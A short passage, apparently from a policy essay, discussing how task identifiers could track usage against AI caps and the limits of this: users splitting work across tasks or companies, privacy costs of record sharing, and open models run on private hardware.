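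Task identifiers work well when the user wants an accurate total, but someone trying to avoid a cap can start a new task for each piece of work. A company might link related accounts through payment details or similar prompts. When a task is split across companies, only the user's coordinating program has access to all of it. To reconstruct the task without the user's help, a regulator would need companies to share records of what their customers do, which would seriously intrude on privacy. Those records would still leave out any work the user did with an open model on private hardware.
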